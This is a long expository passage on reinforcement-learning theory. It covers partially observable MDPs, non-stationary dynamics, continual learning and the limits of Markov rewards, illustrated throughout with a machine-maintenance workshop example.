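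When she believes the machine is faulty with probability 0.10, the same inspection is worth only 0.7, because she would almost certainly keep running the machine anyway. The inspection is worth the most, about 2.9, at a probability of 0.76, where she would otherwise switch from running the machine to repairing it, and it is worth nothing at a probability of 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues emphasise that a POMDP makes no distinction between actions that gather information and actions that change the world. Running the machine earns money and also gives evidence of its condition. A robot that bumps into a wall loses time and learns that the corridor is a dead end. The Bellman equation counts both effects in one sum, so the modeller doesn't need a separate rule for when to explore.

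With hidden states, the best action can nonetheless change in an unexpected order as the belief changes. Monahan describes a machine-maintenance model by Ross in which the items produced give no information about the machine's state and an inspection reveals it fully. As the probability of a fault rises, the best action can go from running to inspecting, back to running, and finally to repairing, so a designer who assumes that a higher probability always calls for more inspection may get the wrong policy. In Monahan's own model of when to stop a process and collect a reward, where tests are imperfect, the best action can change five times as the belief rises.

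### No deadline, and the tiger problem

The argument about plans relies on a fixed number of periods, and without one there can be infinitely many vectors. Sondik treated this case in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978). With discounting, V is still convex, but sometimes no finite set of vectors describes it exactly. A finite set can always come as close as desired, because rewards far in the future count for very little. Sondik also identified a class of policies, which he called finitely transient, whose values have an exact finite description.

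Sondik's method for improving a policy step by step proved hard to use. In *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* (1997), Hansen notes that Sondik reported finding an optimal policy with it for only one problem, a two-state model of marketing. Hansen represented a policy as a finite-state controller, which has a fixed action for each internal state and moves to its next state according to what is observed. On ten test problems, his algorithm was on average 40 to 50 times faster than the usual alternative. He still put the limit for exact methods at about ten or fifteen states, actions or observations.

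Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra brought the model to artificial intelligence, where most planning programs had assumed that the state was known. Some programs could mark a fact as "unknown", but could not represent being fairly sure of it. An agent that is fairly sure of a lock's combination might sensibly try it before looking for better evidence, and with a belief state the agent can compare the two options.

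Their best-known example has two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and identifies the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is put behind one of the two doors at random.

With one step left, the agent should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. Hearing the tiger once on the left makes the agent 85% sure, and hearing it there twice raises that to 97%. With two steps left, the agent should never open a door, even if it is certain. Opening one resets the problem, so the agent would face the last step with no idea where the tiger is. It does better to listen first and open a door at the end.

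When the problem has no end, the optimal policy is to listen until the tiger has been heard two more times on one side than on the other, then open the other door. An agent can follow this policy with a small counter, without calculating probabilities. If listening is right only 65% of the time, the margin rises to five. Kaelbling and colleagues found no way to predict from a problem's size how much memory its best policy will need.

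### How hard the general problem is

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an optimal policy for a POMDP over a finite horizon is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Computer scientists generally believe that the hardest of these need far more than polynomial time. In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022), Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi summarise later results showing that finding a policy within a fixed distance of the best is also PSPACE-hard. They also report that some optimal policies have no description of polynomial length, unless two complexity classes that most researchers think are different turn out to be equal. Such policies would be impractical to store for large problems, even if they were known.

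Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon showed in 1999 that without a deadline, no algorithm can always determine whether some policy reaches a given value. Golowich and colleagues note that this also holds for discounted rewards. The result is compatible with Sondik's approximations. In the workshop, with a discount factor of 0.9, rewards after the first hundred periods change the total by less than 0.01, so a long finite plan is enough to decide almost any comparison. No program can decide every case in which the best achievable value exactly equals the given value.

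All these results are about the worst case. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis used two constructions, and Golowich and colleagues observe that in the simpler one, which shows NP-hardness, the agent gets no information about the hidden state. Few real problems are like that, so it seems worth asking how much an agent with a short memory can achieve when its observations are reasonably good.

### Policies with little or no memory

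A memoryless policy chooses an action from the latest observation alone. In the workshop, the best fixed policy of this kind is to repair the machine after every defective item and otherwise run it. This does little better than never repairing, because many defective items come from good machines.

| What the owner uses | Value of a machine known to be good at the start |
|---|---|
| Nothing (she always runs) | 66.3 |
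| The last item, with a fixed rule | 67.8 |
| The last item, with a randomised rule | 70.3 |
| All the items, through the belief | 72.7 |
| The fault itself, when visible | 78.4 |

The randomised rule repairs with probability 0.4 after a defective item. This helps because a faulty machine soon makes another defective item, which gives it another chance to be repaired, while a good machine usually doesn't. If the owner uses her belief as the state, the problem becomes an MDP again and she doesn't need to randomise. She should repair once her belief passes about 0.76. A single defective item is not enough for that, but two in a row are, unless the first is also the first item after a repair, which gives her no information.

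The losses can be much larger than in the workshop. Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan analysed memoryless policies in 1994, and a problem with two states that look identical to the agent shows the difficulty. In state 1, action A gives a reward of 1 and moves the process to state 2, while action B gives a reward of −1 and leaves it in state 1. In state 2, B gives a reward of 1 and moves the process to state 1, while A gives a reward of −1 and leaves it in state 2.

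An agent that always takes A earns 1 at most once and then loses 1 on every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth −8 if it starts in state 1 and −10 if it starts in state 2. Choosing at random with equal probabilities is worth 0. An agent that remembers only its last action can alternate between A and B, which is worth 10 if its first action is right and 8 if it is wrong. Multiplying the rewards by a thousand also multiplies this gap by a thousand, so a memoryless policy can fall short by any amount. Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard.

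Policies that remember a few recent observations and actions lie in between, and the question is when such a short memory is enough. Monahan attributes the idea to Drake, and Loren Platzman later built an algorithm on it that also bounds how far its result is from optimal.

### Problems where recent evidence is enough

Two people who start with different beliefs about the same machine usually come to agree after watching the same items. Suppose one owner starts with a belief of 0.10 that the machine is faulty, another starts with 0.90, and both then see six perfect items. The first owner's belief moves to 0.18 and the second's to 0.26, so the gap shrinks from 0.80 to 0.08. The starting belief and everything that happened before it now hardly matter, so an owner who remembered only the last six items and guessed the belief they started from would act almost as well as one who remembered everything.

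Golowich and colleagues turned this into a planning algorithm. Their condition, observability, requires that when two beliefs differ, the resulting probabilities for the next observation differ by at least a fixed fraction of the difference between the beliefs. A sensor that reports the true state half the time, and otherwise a random one, satisfies this with a fraction of 0.5. So does the workshop's machine while it is running. The condition doesn't restrict how the hidden state changes, which is useful because engineers can often improve a system's sensors but not its dynamics. But it requires at least as many possible observations as states.

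For problems of this kind, they proved that the expected gap between the two beliefs shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, whatever policy the agent follows. A policy that uses only a short window of recent events is therefore nearly optimal, and an algorithm can find one in quasi-polynomial time, which means that the running time for a problem of size n grows like n raised to a power proportional to the logarithm of n. For a problem of size 1,000, this might mean 10^30 computing steps, which is still too many to run, but an exponential algorithm might need 10^301.

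The guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest. For an observability fraction of 0.5, the detailed proof of exponential decay ensures only that a measure of the gap shrinks by one part in about 18 trillion per step. The owners' beliefs in the example converge far faster, partly because wear moves both beliefs in the same direction, which the theorem does not assume.

Other special cases are easier for different reasons. Some earlier results assumed that the dynamics mix, meaning that the influence of past states fades under every action, which is a strong requirement for a system the agent controls. In another special case, observations are deterministic and each could come from only a few states. If the starting state is known and actions have deterministic effects, the agent always knows the current state.

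Golowich and colleagues also argued that their algorithm could not be much faster. They showed that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for observable POMDPs if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true. The hypothesis says that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. OpenAI proved in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false, as the blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported, so this argument no longer holds. The algorithm and its running time are unaffected because they don't depend on the hypothesis. There is now no proof that a polynomial-time planner is impossible, but the refutation does not provide such a planner.

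A second lower bound in the same paper also assumes the hypothesis. Golowich and colleagues showed that planning is hard under a weaker condition, which requires any two individual states to produce different distributions of observations but does not require this of mixtures of states. Suppose state 1 always shows x, state 2 always shows y, and state 3 shows each half the time. Every pair of states differs, but an agent that considers states 1 and 2 equally likely expects the same observations as it would in state 3. The PSPACE-hardness of the general problem does not depend on the hypothesis.

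### What a POMDP still takes for granted

A POMDP drops the assumption that the agent sees the state, but still assumes that the agent knows how the state changes. Kaelbling and colleagues describe their problem as planning with "a complete and correct model" of the world's dynamics. Monahan separates POMDPs from other Bayesian decision problems on this ground, because the agent in a POMDP learns only about the current state of the hidden process.

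The belief Bellman equation shows why the model must be correct. Its reward term is the average of R under the agent's belief, so, as Kaelbling and colleagues remark, the agent seems to be rewarded just for believing that it is in a good state. They answer that the belief matches the true probabilities because it comes from a correct model, which is no answer if the model is wrong.

Suppose the workshop owner mistakenly thinks that a good machine never turns faulty, and has just repaired hers. She therefore gives probability 0 to its being faulty. Bayes' rule multiplies that 0 by the weight of each new observation, so it stays 0 however many defective items she sees. She never repairs the machine again and values her position at 90, but it is actually worth 66.3. It would be worth 72.7 if she acted on the right model.

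She can partly protect herself by treating the rate of wear as part of the hidden state. If the rate might be 0.05 or 0.15 per period, there are four hidden states, one for each combination of rate and condition, and the belief update works on them as before. Bellman and Kalaba's estimate of an unknown probability is a similar idea. But she has to list the possible rates in advance, and the rate must be the same in every period, because a POMDP assumes that the rules by which the hidden state changes are fixed.

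The agent also remains outside the process. Its belief now serves as the state, but the belief only records what the agent knows, and P and O never depend on it. If the machine's operator worked less carefully whenever he sensed that the owner suspected a fault, the chance of a defective item would depend on the owner's belief, and the equations of this section would no longer describe her problem.

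## Stationary dynamics, and learning in a world that changes

MDPs and POMDPs assume that the transition probabilities and rewards, together called the dynamics, do not change over time (are stationary). Researchers also call a policy stationary if it does not depend on the time step, and a probability distribution over states stationary if it stays the same once the process reaches it.

Suppose the workshop owner starts with a good machine and repairs every fault. The chance that the machine is faulty is 0 in the first period, 0.1 in the second and 0.09 in the third, and it settles at 1/11. The dynamics and the policy are stationary throughout, but the distribution over states takes a few periods to become stationary. If the workshop has a closing date, the best policy changes over time even though the dynamics are still stationary. Sometimes the distribution over states never settles. *Ergodicity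 in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cover as much distance as possible. Its position keeps changing even if its policy and its world stay fixed.

### A machine that starts to fail more often

Suppose a good machine now turns faulty with probability 0.5 per period instead of 0.1, and everything else is as before. A repaired machine then stays good for two periods on average instead of ten, and the best policy is never to repair. Under that policy a faulty machine is worth 40.0 and a good one 49.1, compared with 36.9 and 46.6 under the old policy of repairing every fault.

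An owner who doesn't notice the change and keeps her old rule loses about 8% on a faulty machine. She makes a larger error in valuing a good machine, which she still puts at 78.4 although it is now worth less than 50, so she would turn down an offer of 60 for it.

Some changes do not affect the best policy. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, the owner should keep repairing until the chance of a fault passes 0.44. A more patient owner, with a discount factor above about 0.95, should keep repairing even when the chance of a fault is 0.5.

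The owner also has to find out that the rate has changed. Suppose she has run a good machine 900 times and seen it turn faulty 90 times. If she estimates the rate from all her records, she needs about 5,580 more runs of a good machine before the estimate passes 0.44. If she uses only the last 100 such runs, she needs about 87. But 100 runs is a small sample, and even when all of them come after the change, her estimate will fall below 0.44 about 14% of the time. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a trade-off between remembering and forgetting.

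Once she stops repairing, her machine stays faulty, so she collects no more data about good machines. She would never know if the rate fell back to 0.1.

### Putting the change into the state

One remedy is to make time part of the state. If the transition probabilities depend on the time t, an agent can use the pair (t, s) in place of s, and the probabilities for pairs are fixed. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, take the equivalent approach of using a separate value function and policy for each time step. In a small grid world whose dynamics change, their time-indexed version of Q-learning found the best route, while ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state, did not.

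This works if the agent can attempt the task many times from the start, so that step 12 of one attempt is evidence about step 12 of the next. In a process that runs only once, each value of t occurs once, so an agent can use the pair (t, s) only if it already knows how the rules depend on t. The owner in the first section did, knowing which day repairs would become more expensive.

Chen and Allen also let the discount factor vary with time and exceed 1 for a while, as long as the total weight on future rewards stays bounded. Their example is Japan, where interest rates were negative for eight years from 2016, so money due later was worth more than the same amount in hand.

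Age is often a better state variable than the date. Bellman's item counts are like age, and because a count returns to zero after an examination, the same states recur. The owner must know that age drives the change and be able to observe it.

If she has no such variable to observe, she can suppose that the world has a hidden mode that occasionally switches between calm, with a fault rate of 0.1, and rough, with a fault rate of 0.5. The machine's condition and the mode together then form the state of a POMDP with stationary dynamics.

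This makes her much quicker to notice a change. Suppose she gives the rough mode a 1% probability. Each time a good machine turns faulty after a single run, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the rough mode by 5. Three such faults in a row, with a repair after each, raise the probability to 56%, and a fourth raises it to 86%. These figures ignore the small chance that the mode switches in the meantime. Under the model, she should also occasionally repair a faulty machine after concluding that the mode is rough, because the chance that the calm mode has returned grows with time.

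She learns so quickly because she assumed that there are two modes and that she knows the fault rate in each and how often they switch. She also needs the modes to come back. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, point out that old evidence becomes useful again when an old regime returns, but is out of date after a one-way drift.

### A limit on the total amount of change

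The owner may know none of this and still assume that the world doesn't change too much. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, express this as a variation budget. At each step they take the largest change in expected reward over all states and actions, and they add these changes up over time. They do the same for transitions, measuring each change by the sum of the absolute differences in the probabilities of the next states. When the fault rate jumps from 0.1 to 0.5, the probabilities of good and faulty go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, which adds 0.8 to the total. A rate that rises by 0.001 in each of 400 periods also adds 0.8.

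To judge a learner in such a world, researchers need something to compare it with. The textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that there may be no single optimal policy when the world can change, and defines dynamic regret, which compares the agent with the sequence of policies that were optimal at each moment. Mao and colleagues prove a bound on it for tasks made up of episodes with H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1. Over T steps in total, with S states, A actions and a budget of Δ, their algorithm's dynamic regret is, with high probability, at most about

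S^(1/3) × A^(1/3) × Δ^(1/3) × H × T^(2/3)

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm discards everything it has learned at scheduled times and starts again with optimistic estimates, so that it explores.

A rough calculation shows where the exponents come from. Suppose the agent restarts every L steps. It loses about √L in reward each time it learns from scratch, and it restarts T/L times, so learning loses T/√L in total. Between restarts the agent uses data that are up to L steps old, and the drift loses it about another Δ × L in total. Lengthening L reduces the first loss but increases the second. The two are equal when L is (T/Δ)^(2/3), and the total loss is then proportional to Δ^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With a million steps and Δ equal to 1, the agent should restart about every 10,000 steps.

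If Δ is fixed and T grows eightfold, the regret bound grows fourfold, so the bound on the average loss per step halves. In a stationary world the average loss would fall faster, because the regret of good algorithms there grows like √T. If the world keeps changing at a steady rate, Δ grows in proportion to T, so the bound does too, and the average loss per step never disappears. Mao and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this, since every algorithm must sometimes have a regret of nearly the same size, with H^(2/3) in place of H.

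The restart schedule depends on Δ, which an agent rarely knows. Mao and colleagues have a second algorithm that doesn't need Δ, but its bound has an extra term that grows like T^(3/4). *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues the work on restarts, with the same notions of budget and regret.

Forgetting old data is also riskier in an MDP than in a choice between slot machines. A window of recent data can mix observations from different regimes, and Cheung and colleagues show that the resulting estimates can make some states look almost unreachable even though every real regime was easy to move around in. They address this by making the agent more optimistic than the data justify. They also assume that the changes don't depend on the agent's policy, which excludes environments that react to the agent.

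| Remedy | What the agent has to know in advance |
|---|---|
| The date as part of the state | How the rules depend on the date, unless the task restarts many times |
| Age as part of the state | That age drives the change, and how to observe it |
| A hidden mode | The possible modes, the rules in each, and how often they switch |
| A variation budget | The total amount of change, or else it accepts a weaker guarantee |

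### Other learners

The rules one agent faces can also change because another agent is learning, even if the world itself stays the same. Suppose a second operator uses the owner's machine in every period, and the fault rate is 0.1 when he uses it gently and 0.5 when he uses it hard. If he uses it hard with probability p, the owner faces a fault rate of 0.1 + 0.4p. As he learns that hard use suits him, p rises, and once it passes about 0.86 she should stop repairing, although the machine still responds to their actions as it did before.

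Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, a paper of March 2026, states this in general. Several agents act in a shared process with fixed rules, known as a Markov game. One of them is the focal agent, and the others, its peers, keep their policies fixed during an episode and update them between episodes. Averaging over the peers' actions gives the transition probabilities that the focal agent faces in episode e:

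Pₑ(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) × πₑ(b | s)

Here b is the peers' joint action, πₑ is their policies in that episode, and the sum runs over all b. The rewards are obtained in the same way. Malenfant proves that the focal agent has exactly the same experience and expected return in this ordinary MDP as in the game. The focal agent therefore faces a new MDP every time a peer changes its policy, even if the focal agent itself is not learning.

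The total movement of the peers' policies then acts as a variation budget. Malenfant uses it to work out how long a pattern shared by most successful runs, such as finding the key before going to the door, is guaranteed to last. When each peer update is at most proportional to a learning rate η, the guaranteed lifetime is proportional to 1/η, so halving η doubles it. The guarantee is weaker when success is rare. If one run in ten succeeds, a shift of 0.01 in the probabilities of whole runs can lower the share of successes that contain the pattern by up to 0.1. In a corridor problem that can be solved exactly, the lifetimes were almost perfectly proportional to 1/η. The evidence from peers that actually learn is weaker because it comes from an exploratory analysis of eight pairings.

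The focal agent could recover a stationary model by adding the peers' policies and learning rules to the state, but it usually can't observe either.

### Decisions that cannot be undone

Even under stationary rules, an agent may be able to do something it can't reverse. Bellman's 1957 paper excludes this by assuming that, whatever the current state and decision, every state has a probability of at least some fixed d > 0 of coming next. No decision can then close off any part of the state space. Under this assumption, Bellman proved that the best undiscounted total return over N stages grows like N × r, with the same rate r from every starting state. A bad start lowers that total by only a bounded amount, however long the process lasts.

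The workshop doesn't meet this condition, because running a faulty machine never makes it good. Bellman knew that the condition was stronger than he needed. He wrote that the equations need to describe one interlinked system and not "two independent systems arbitrarily considered as one system". Under the policy of repairing the machine when it is good and running it when it is faulty, the workshop is two such systems, because a good machine stays good and earns −5 at every step, while a faulty one stays faulty and earns 4.

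Later papers impose weaker conditions. Cheung and colleagues assume only that, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second in a finite expected time. The workshop satisfies this, since a good machine turns faulty after ten runs on average and a repair takes one period. An option to sell the machine for good would break the condition. An owner who knew the probabilities could still use the discounted Bellman equation to decide when to sell. But an agent that has to learn by trying actions will sooner or later try selling, and it can't then get the machine back.

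Baumann and colleagues approach this through ergodicity. A reward process is ergodic if the average reward along one very long run equals the average over many separate runs. In their example, a delivery robot earns 100 for each delivery and loses 1 per time step. The safe route takes 20 steps and earns 80 per trip. The direct route takes 10 steps and earns about 89 per trip on average, because each trip has a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A robot that always takes the direct route has only a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips.

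The routes should be compared by expected total reward, not by average reward per trip. If the destroyed robot is modeled as a state with no further rewards, the direct route can never earn more than 8,910 in expectation, and the safe route passes that total after 112 trips. The optimal policy in a standard MDP with a long enough horizon is therefore to take the safe route.

Their other example is harder to answer in this way. An agent starts with 100 and stakes all of it on a fair coin in every round, gaining 50% or losing 40%. Its expected wealth grows by 5% per round. After two rounds the four equally likely outcomes are 225, 90, 90 and 36, so three out of four leave it poorer. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about 13,000, but the typical agent has about 0.5. Adding wealth to the state makes the process Markov and its rules stationary, but the distribution of wealth never settles,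 and a few enormous fortunes account for nearly all of the expected wealth. Staking everything is still the right policy for maximising expected wealth, but doing well in a single run requires a different objective, and the agent's designer has to choose between them.

### Learning that never finishes

Under the standard theory, learning ends once the agent finds an optimal policy. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that treating learning as the search for a solution is one of three habits that hold the field back. The other two are modelling environments in detail while neglecting agents, and treating every goal as the maximisation of reward. Abel and his colleagues want researchers to study learning as endless adaptation, but admit that it is then unclear how to measure progress.

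Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, had already made the idea precise. They start with a set of basic policies, such as every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and describe any agent as if it picked one member of the set after each new observation. Some agents eventually settle on one member for good, and those that never do are continual learners. A problem is continual reinforcement learning if all of its best agents are continual learners.

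Abel and colleagues give an example with ten grid worlds that have different walls and rewards. At each step there is a 0.001 chance that the current world switches to another, and the agent can't see which one it is in. They compared a version of Q-learning that kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate with one that reduced its adjustments to zero over time. The first collected more reward over 250 runs, which they call unsurprising.

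The example is a hidden-mode problem, and as a POMDP it has stationary dynamics and a best policy that maps beliefs to actions. An agent with this policy could stop searching, though it would still update its beliefs by a fixed rule. The problem is continual only because the basic policies in the example depend on the agent's current position alone. Abel and colleagues prove that, except in a special case, some other choice of basic policies turns a continual problem into an ordinary one. They argue that the choice isn't arbitrary in practice, because memory and computing power limit which policies a designer can use.

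Bowling and Elelimy go further and drop the MDP. In the journal version of their 2025 paper, written with David Szepesvari and Martha White, the environment is any function that gives the probabilities of the next observation from the whole history and the latest action. It need not have recurring states. They object to the assumptions that usually come with both MDPs and POMDPs, above all that the agent can return to an earlier situation, so switching to a POMDP would not meet their objection.

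Since such an agent has no optimal policy, they propose measuring its deviation regret. At each step, they calculate how much more reward the agent would earn from then on, given its actual history, if it changed its policy in some systematic way. They then average this over time. In their two-state example, staying in state 2 gives a reward of 2 per step, staying in state 1 gives 1, and switching between them gives −10. With a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that has strayed into state 1 should stay there, because staying is worth 2 and going back is worth −8. Deviation regret doesn't penalize the agent at later steps for the earlier mistake.

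They also ran PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on a simulated swimmer that never restarts. All ten runs learned for a while and then lost the ability, and all had failed by 20 million steps. Earlier versions of the same networks would have done better from almost every point where the researchers tested them, so the agents had been able to represent a better policy but had not kept it.

Deviation regret has a weakness when actions are irreversible. A robot that destroys itself on its first day has no better option on any later day, so its average regret falls towards zero. Bowling and Elelimy accept that the measure can't rank agents that end up in different situations, and offer it as a test of whether an agent is adapting well to its own situation.

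An obvious reply is that a larger stationary model can contain the change. Powell would say that if a world's rules seem to change, its state leaves something out. Abel and colleagues come close to conceding this when they note that an environment defined on histories already covers rules that vary with time. The function from histories to probabilities is itself fixed.

The reply is mathematically correct, but its usefulness to an agent depends on whether the agent can write down the larger model. The workshop owner could do so only because somebody had told her the two rates. An agent with limited memory may be unable to hold the larger model at all. Kumar (2025) argues in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that such limits can make it worthwhile to keep adapting forever, even in a stationary environment. According to the "big world hypothesis", every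 agent in the real world is in this position.

The practical question is what should change as the agent adapts. Run and Ding survey systems whose weights stay fixed after training and which adapt only through the recent experience in their context, much as the owner adapts through her belief. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that a deployed system should keep updating its policy wherever it still receives a reliable reward signal, and doubt that a finite context is enough. They cite the code-completion system Cursor Tab, which retrains on fresh user feedback every 1.5 to 2 hours. It made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. The ride-hailing company Lyft reported more than $30 million a year in extra revenue from a matching system that learns while it runs. These results show that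 live feedback is valuable, but they don't compare continual updating with less frequent retraining, such as once a month.

The main argument for a fixed policy is safety, because engineers can test it thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues answer that a fixed policy gets worse as the world moves away from the test conditions, and that people then have to retrain it. That is a good reason not to rely on one test forever, but a policy that changes every two hours needs checking just as often. They therefore ask for constant monitoring and a fallback policy that can take over if the learner goes wrong.

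## Reward as a fixed function of the state

The reward function R(s, a) adds two assumptions about the agent's goal. The first is that a designer can write any goal as a sum of rewards, each attached to a state and an action. The second is that the standard behind the rewards never changes, so the same event earns the same reward whatever the agent has done to the people who judge it.

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is the best-known statement of the first assumption. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward, a single number that the agent receives at each step. The reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state and action.

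### A task that no Markov reward expresses

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers a designer who has a task in mind and chooses a reward for a learning agent to maximise. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each form, the paper proves that there is a task, in some environment, that no Markov reward captures.

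A fixed reward function can single out one acceptable policy if that policy is deterministic and stationary. The designer can give a reward of 1 for the action that the policy would take in each state and 0 for any other action. Problems arise when several policies are acceptable but mixtures of them are not.

The clearest example in the paper has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one of the states. The same problem arises in a workshop that alternates day and night shifts. The owner wants one of her two operators, Ann and Ben, to work all the days and the other all the nights, and doesn't care who works which.

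A Markov reward here consists of four numbers, one for each pairing of a shift with an operator. A policy's value is the number for whoever works days plus the number for whoever works nights, each multiplied by a weight that comes from discounting. The two acceptable policies split the shifts between Ann and Ben, and the two unacceptable ones give every shift to one person. Each pair of policies uses all four numbers once, with the same weights, so the values in each pair add up to the same total. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both be worth more than the unacceptable ones. For example, if the owner sets a reward of 1 for Ann by day, 1 for Ben by night and 0 otherwise, the policy with Ben by day and Ann by night is worth 0, less than having Ann work every shift.

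Such tasks are not rare. Abel and his co-authors drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no Markov reward. The share of sets with a Markov reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments and no single reward that works in both, so the designer needs to know where the agent will operate.

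### When a Markov reward exists

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, looked for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between lotteries in which chance decides which history occurs. One policy is better than another if, from some time onwards, the lottery over histories that it produces is always the better one. Four of their conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

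- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble with A as the prize to the same gamble with B as the prize.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

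Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet these conditions exactly when we can give every history a number, its utility, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. We can then define the agent's reward for each step as the resulting change in its history's utility, and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But each reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so it is Markov only if the state is the full history.

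The fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference, applies when the same step t (one observation and one action) is added to the front of two histories, A and B. The strength of the person's preference between them must then be multiplied by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on t and not on A or B. Lotteries can express this without any numbers for strength. If γ(t) is 1, for example, a fair coin toss between "t, then A" and B must be exactly as good as a fair coin toss between "t, then B" and A.

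It is a short way from here to a reward. Write u for utility, set the utility of the empty history to 0, and compare any history h with the empty one. Putting t in front of both gives u(t, then h) − u(t) = γ(t) × u(h), or

u(t, then h) = u(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The value is the reward for step t plus the discounted value of what follows. Bowling et al. prove that a Markov reward exists if and only if the preferences satisfy all five conditions. The discount factor in their result may vary from step to step, so a goal that meets the conditions may still not fit a standard MDP with one fixed γ.

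The owner's rule about shifts violates the fifth condition, under which a step placed in front of two histories can weaken or erase the preference between them but can't reverse it. After Ann has worked the day, a night with Ben is better than a night with Ann, but after Ben has worked the day, a night with Ann is better.

### Which failures memory repairs

If a goal satisfies the first four conditions and fails only the fifth, adding history to the state always helps, because the rewards described above are then Markov. The modeller rarely needs the whole history. Other goals fail for reasons that adding history cannot fix.

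| Goal | Where it fails | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| A different operator on each shift | Timing | The previous operator |
| A cautious attitude to total reward | Timing | The total so far |
| High earnings with a limit on average defects | Independence and continuity | No memory is enough |
| Safety first, at any price | Continuity | A second reward, with lower priority |
| Always being able to go back | It concerns what could happen, not what does | Knowledge of the environment |

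If the state includes the previous operator, the owner can give a reward of 1 whenever the operator changes, and both arrangements she finds acceptable then earn the maximum reward.

Markov rewards similarly cannot represent caution about risk, as Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. Many people would rather have 5 for certain than a half chance of 11, and economists represent this with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate show that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, if two Markov rewards rank every possible sequence of states and actions identically, the total of one is the total of the other, rescaled and shifted, so applying such a utility to the total of one Markov reward cannot give the total of another. Their proof covers every sequence one could write down, including those that a particular environment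 rules out.

Once the state includes the total so far, though, the designer can set the reward to the change in that total's utility. In the last section's coin game, an agent that staked everything each round had rising expected wealth but typically ended with almost nothing. If that agent's reward is the change in the logarithm of its wealth, staking everything gives an average reward of about −0.05 per round, so it will refuse the bet. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) cites 2025 work that uses such an enlarged state for goals like keeping the total within a given range.

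A limit on an average is harder to express as a reward. Suppose the owner wants the highest earnings possible with at most one defective item a day on average. Plan A earns 1 a day with one defect, and plan B earns 3 with two, so she prefers A. Now suppose that, under either plan, there is an even chance that she closes for the day instead, earning nothing and making no defects. Both mixtures respect the limit, but the one with B earns 1.5 on average and the one with A earns 0.5, so she now prefers B, which violates independence. Bowling et al. give a similar example. A reward computed from the complete history would not help, because it gives each history a fixed value, and here the value of a day with many defects depends on how likely days with few defects are.

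Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a goal combining the expected totals of several rewards only if the goal is equivalent to a weighted sum of those totals. Suppose the goal is to raise the lower of two expected totals, and one plan yields 1 and 0 while another yields 0 and 1. Each plan scores 0, but tossing a coin to choose between them scores 0.5. Under a single Markov reward, the coin toss would score the average of the two plans, so it could not rank above both. Skalse and Abate explain the failure by noting that the best choice may depend on the reward received so far. Remembering past rewards solves that problem if the goal is the lower of the two actual totals, but not if it is the lower of the two expected totals.

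A penalty on variance is a common way to discourage risk. Bowling and his co-authors describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a further 0 or 1. If its goal is the average total minus three times the variance, it should choose the opposite of what it received. Its total is then always 1, which scores 1, while always choosing 1 scores only 0.75. They attribute the problem to the timing condition and fix it by enlarging the state. This gives the right policy, but I think their explanation is incomplete. A certain 1 scores higher than a certain 0, yet a fair coin toss between 1 and 0 scores −0.25, which is worse than a certain 0. This is another failure of independence, so a reward on the larger state can reproduce the best choice in this example but not the goal's whole ranking.

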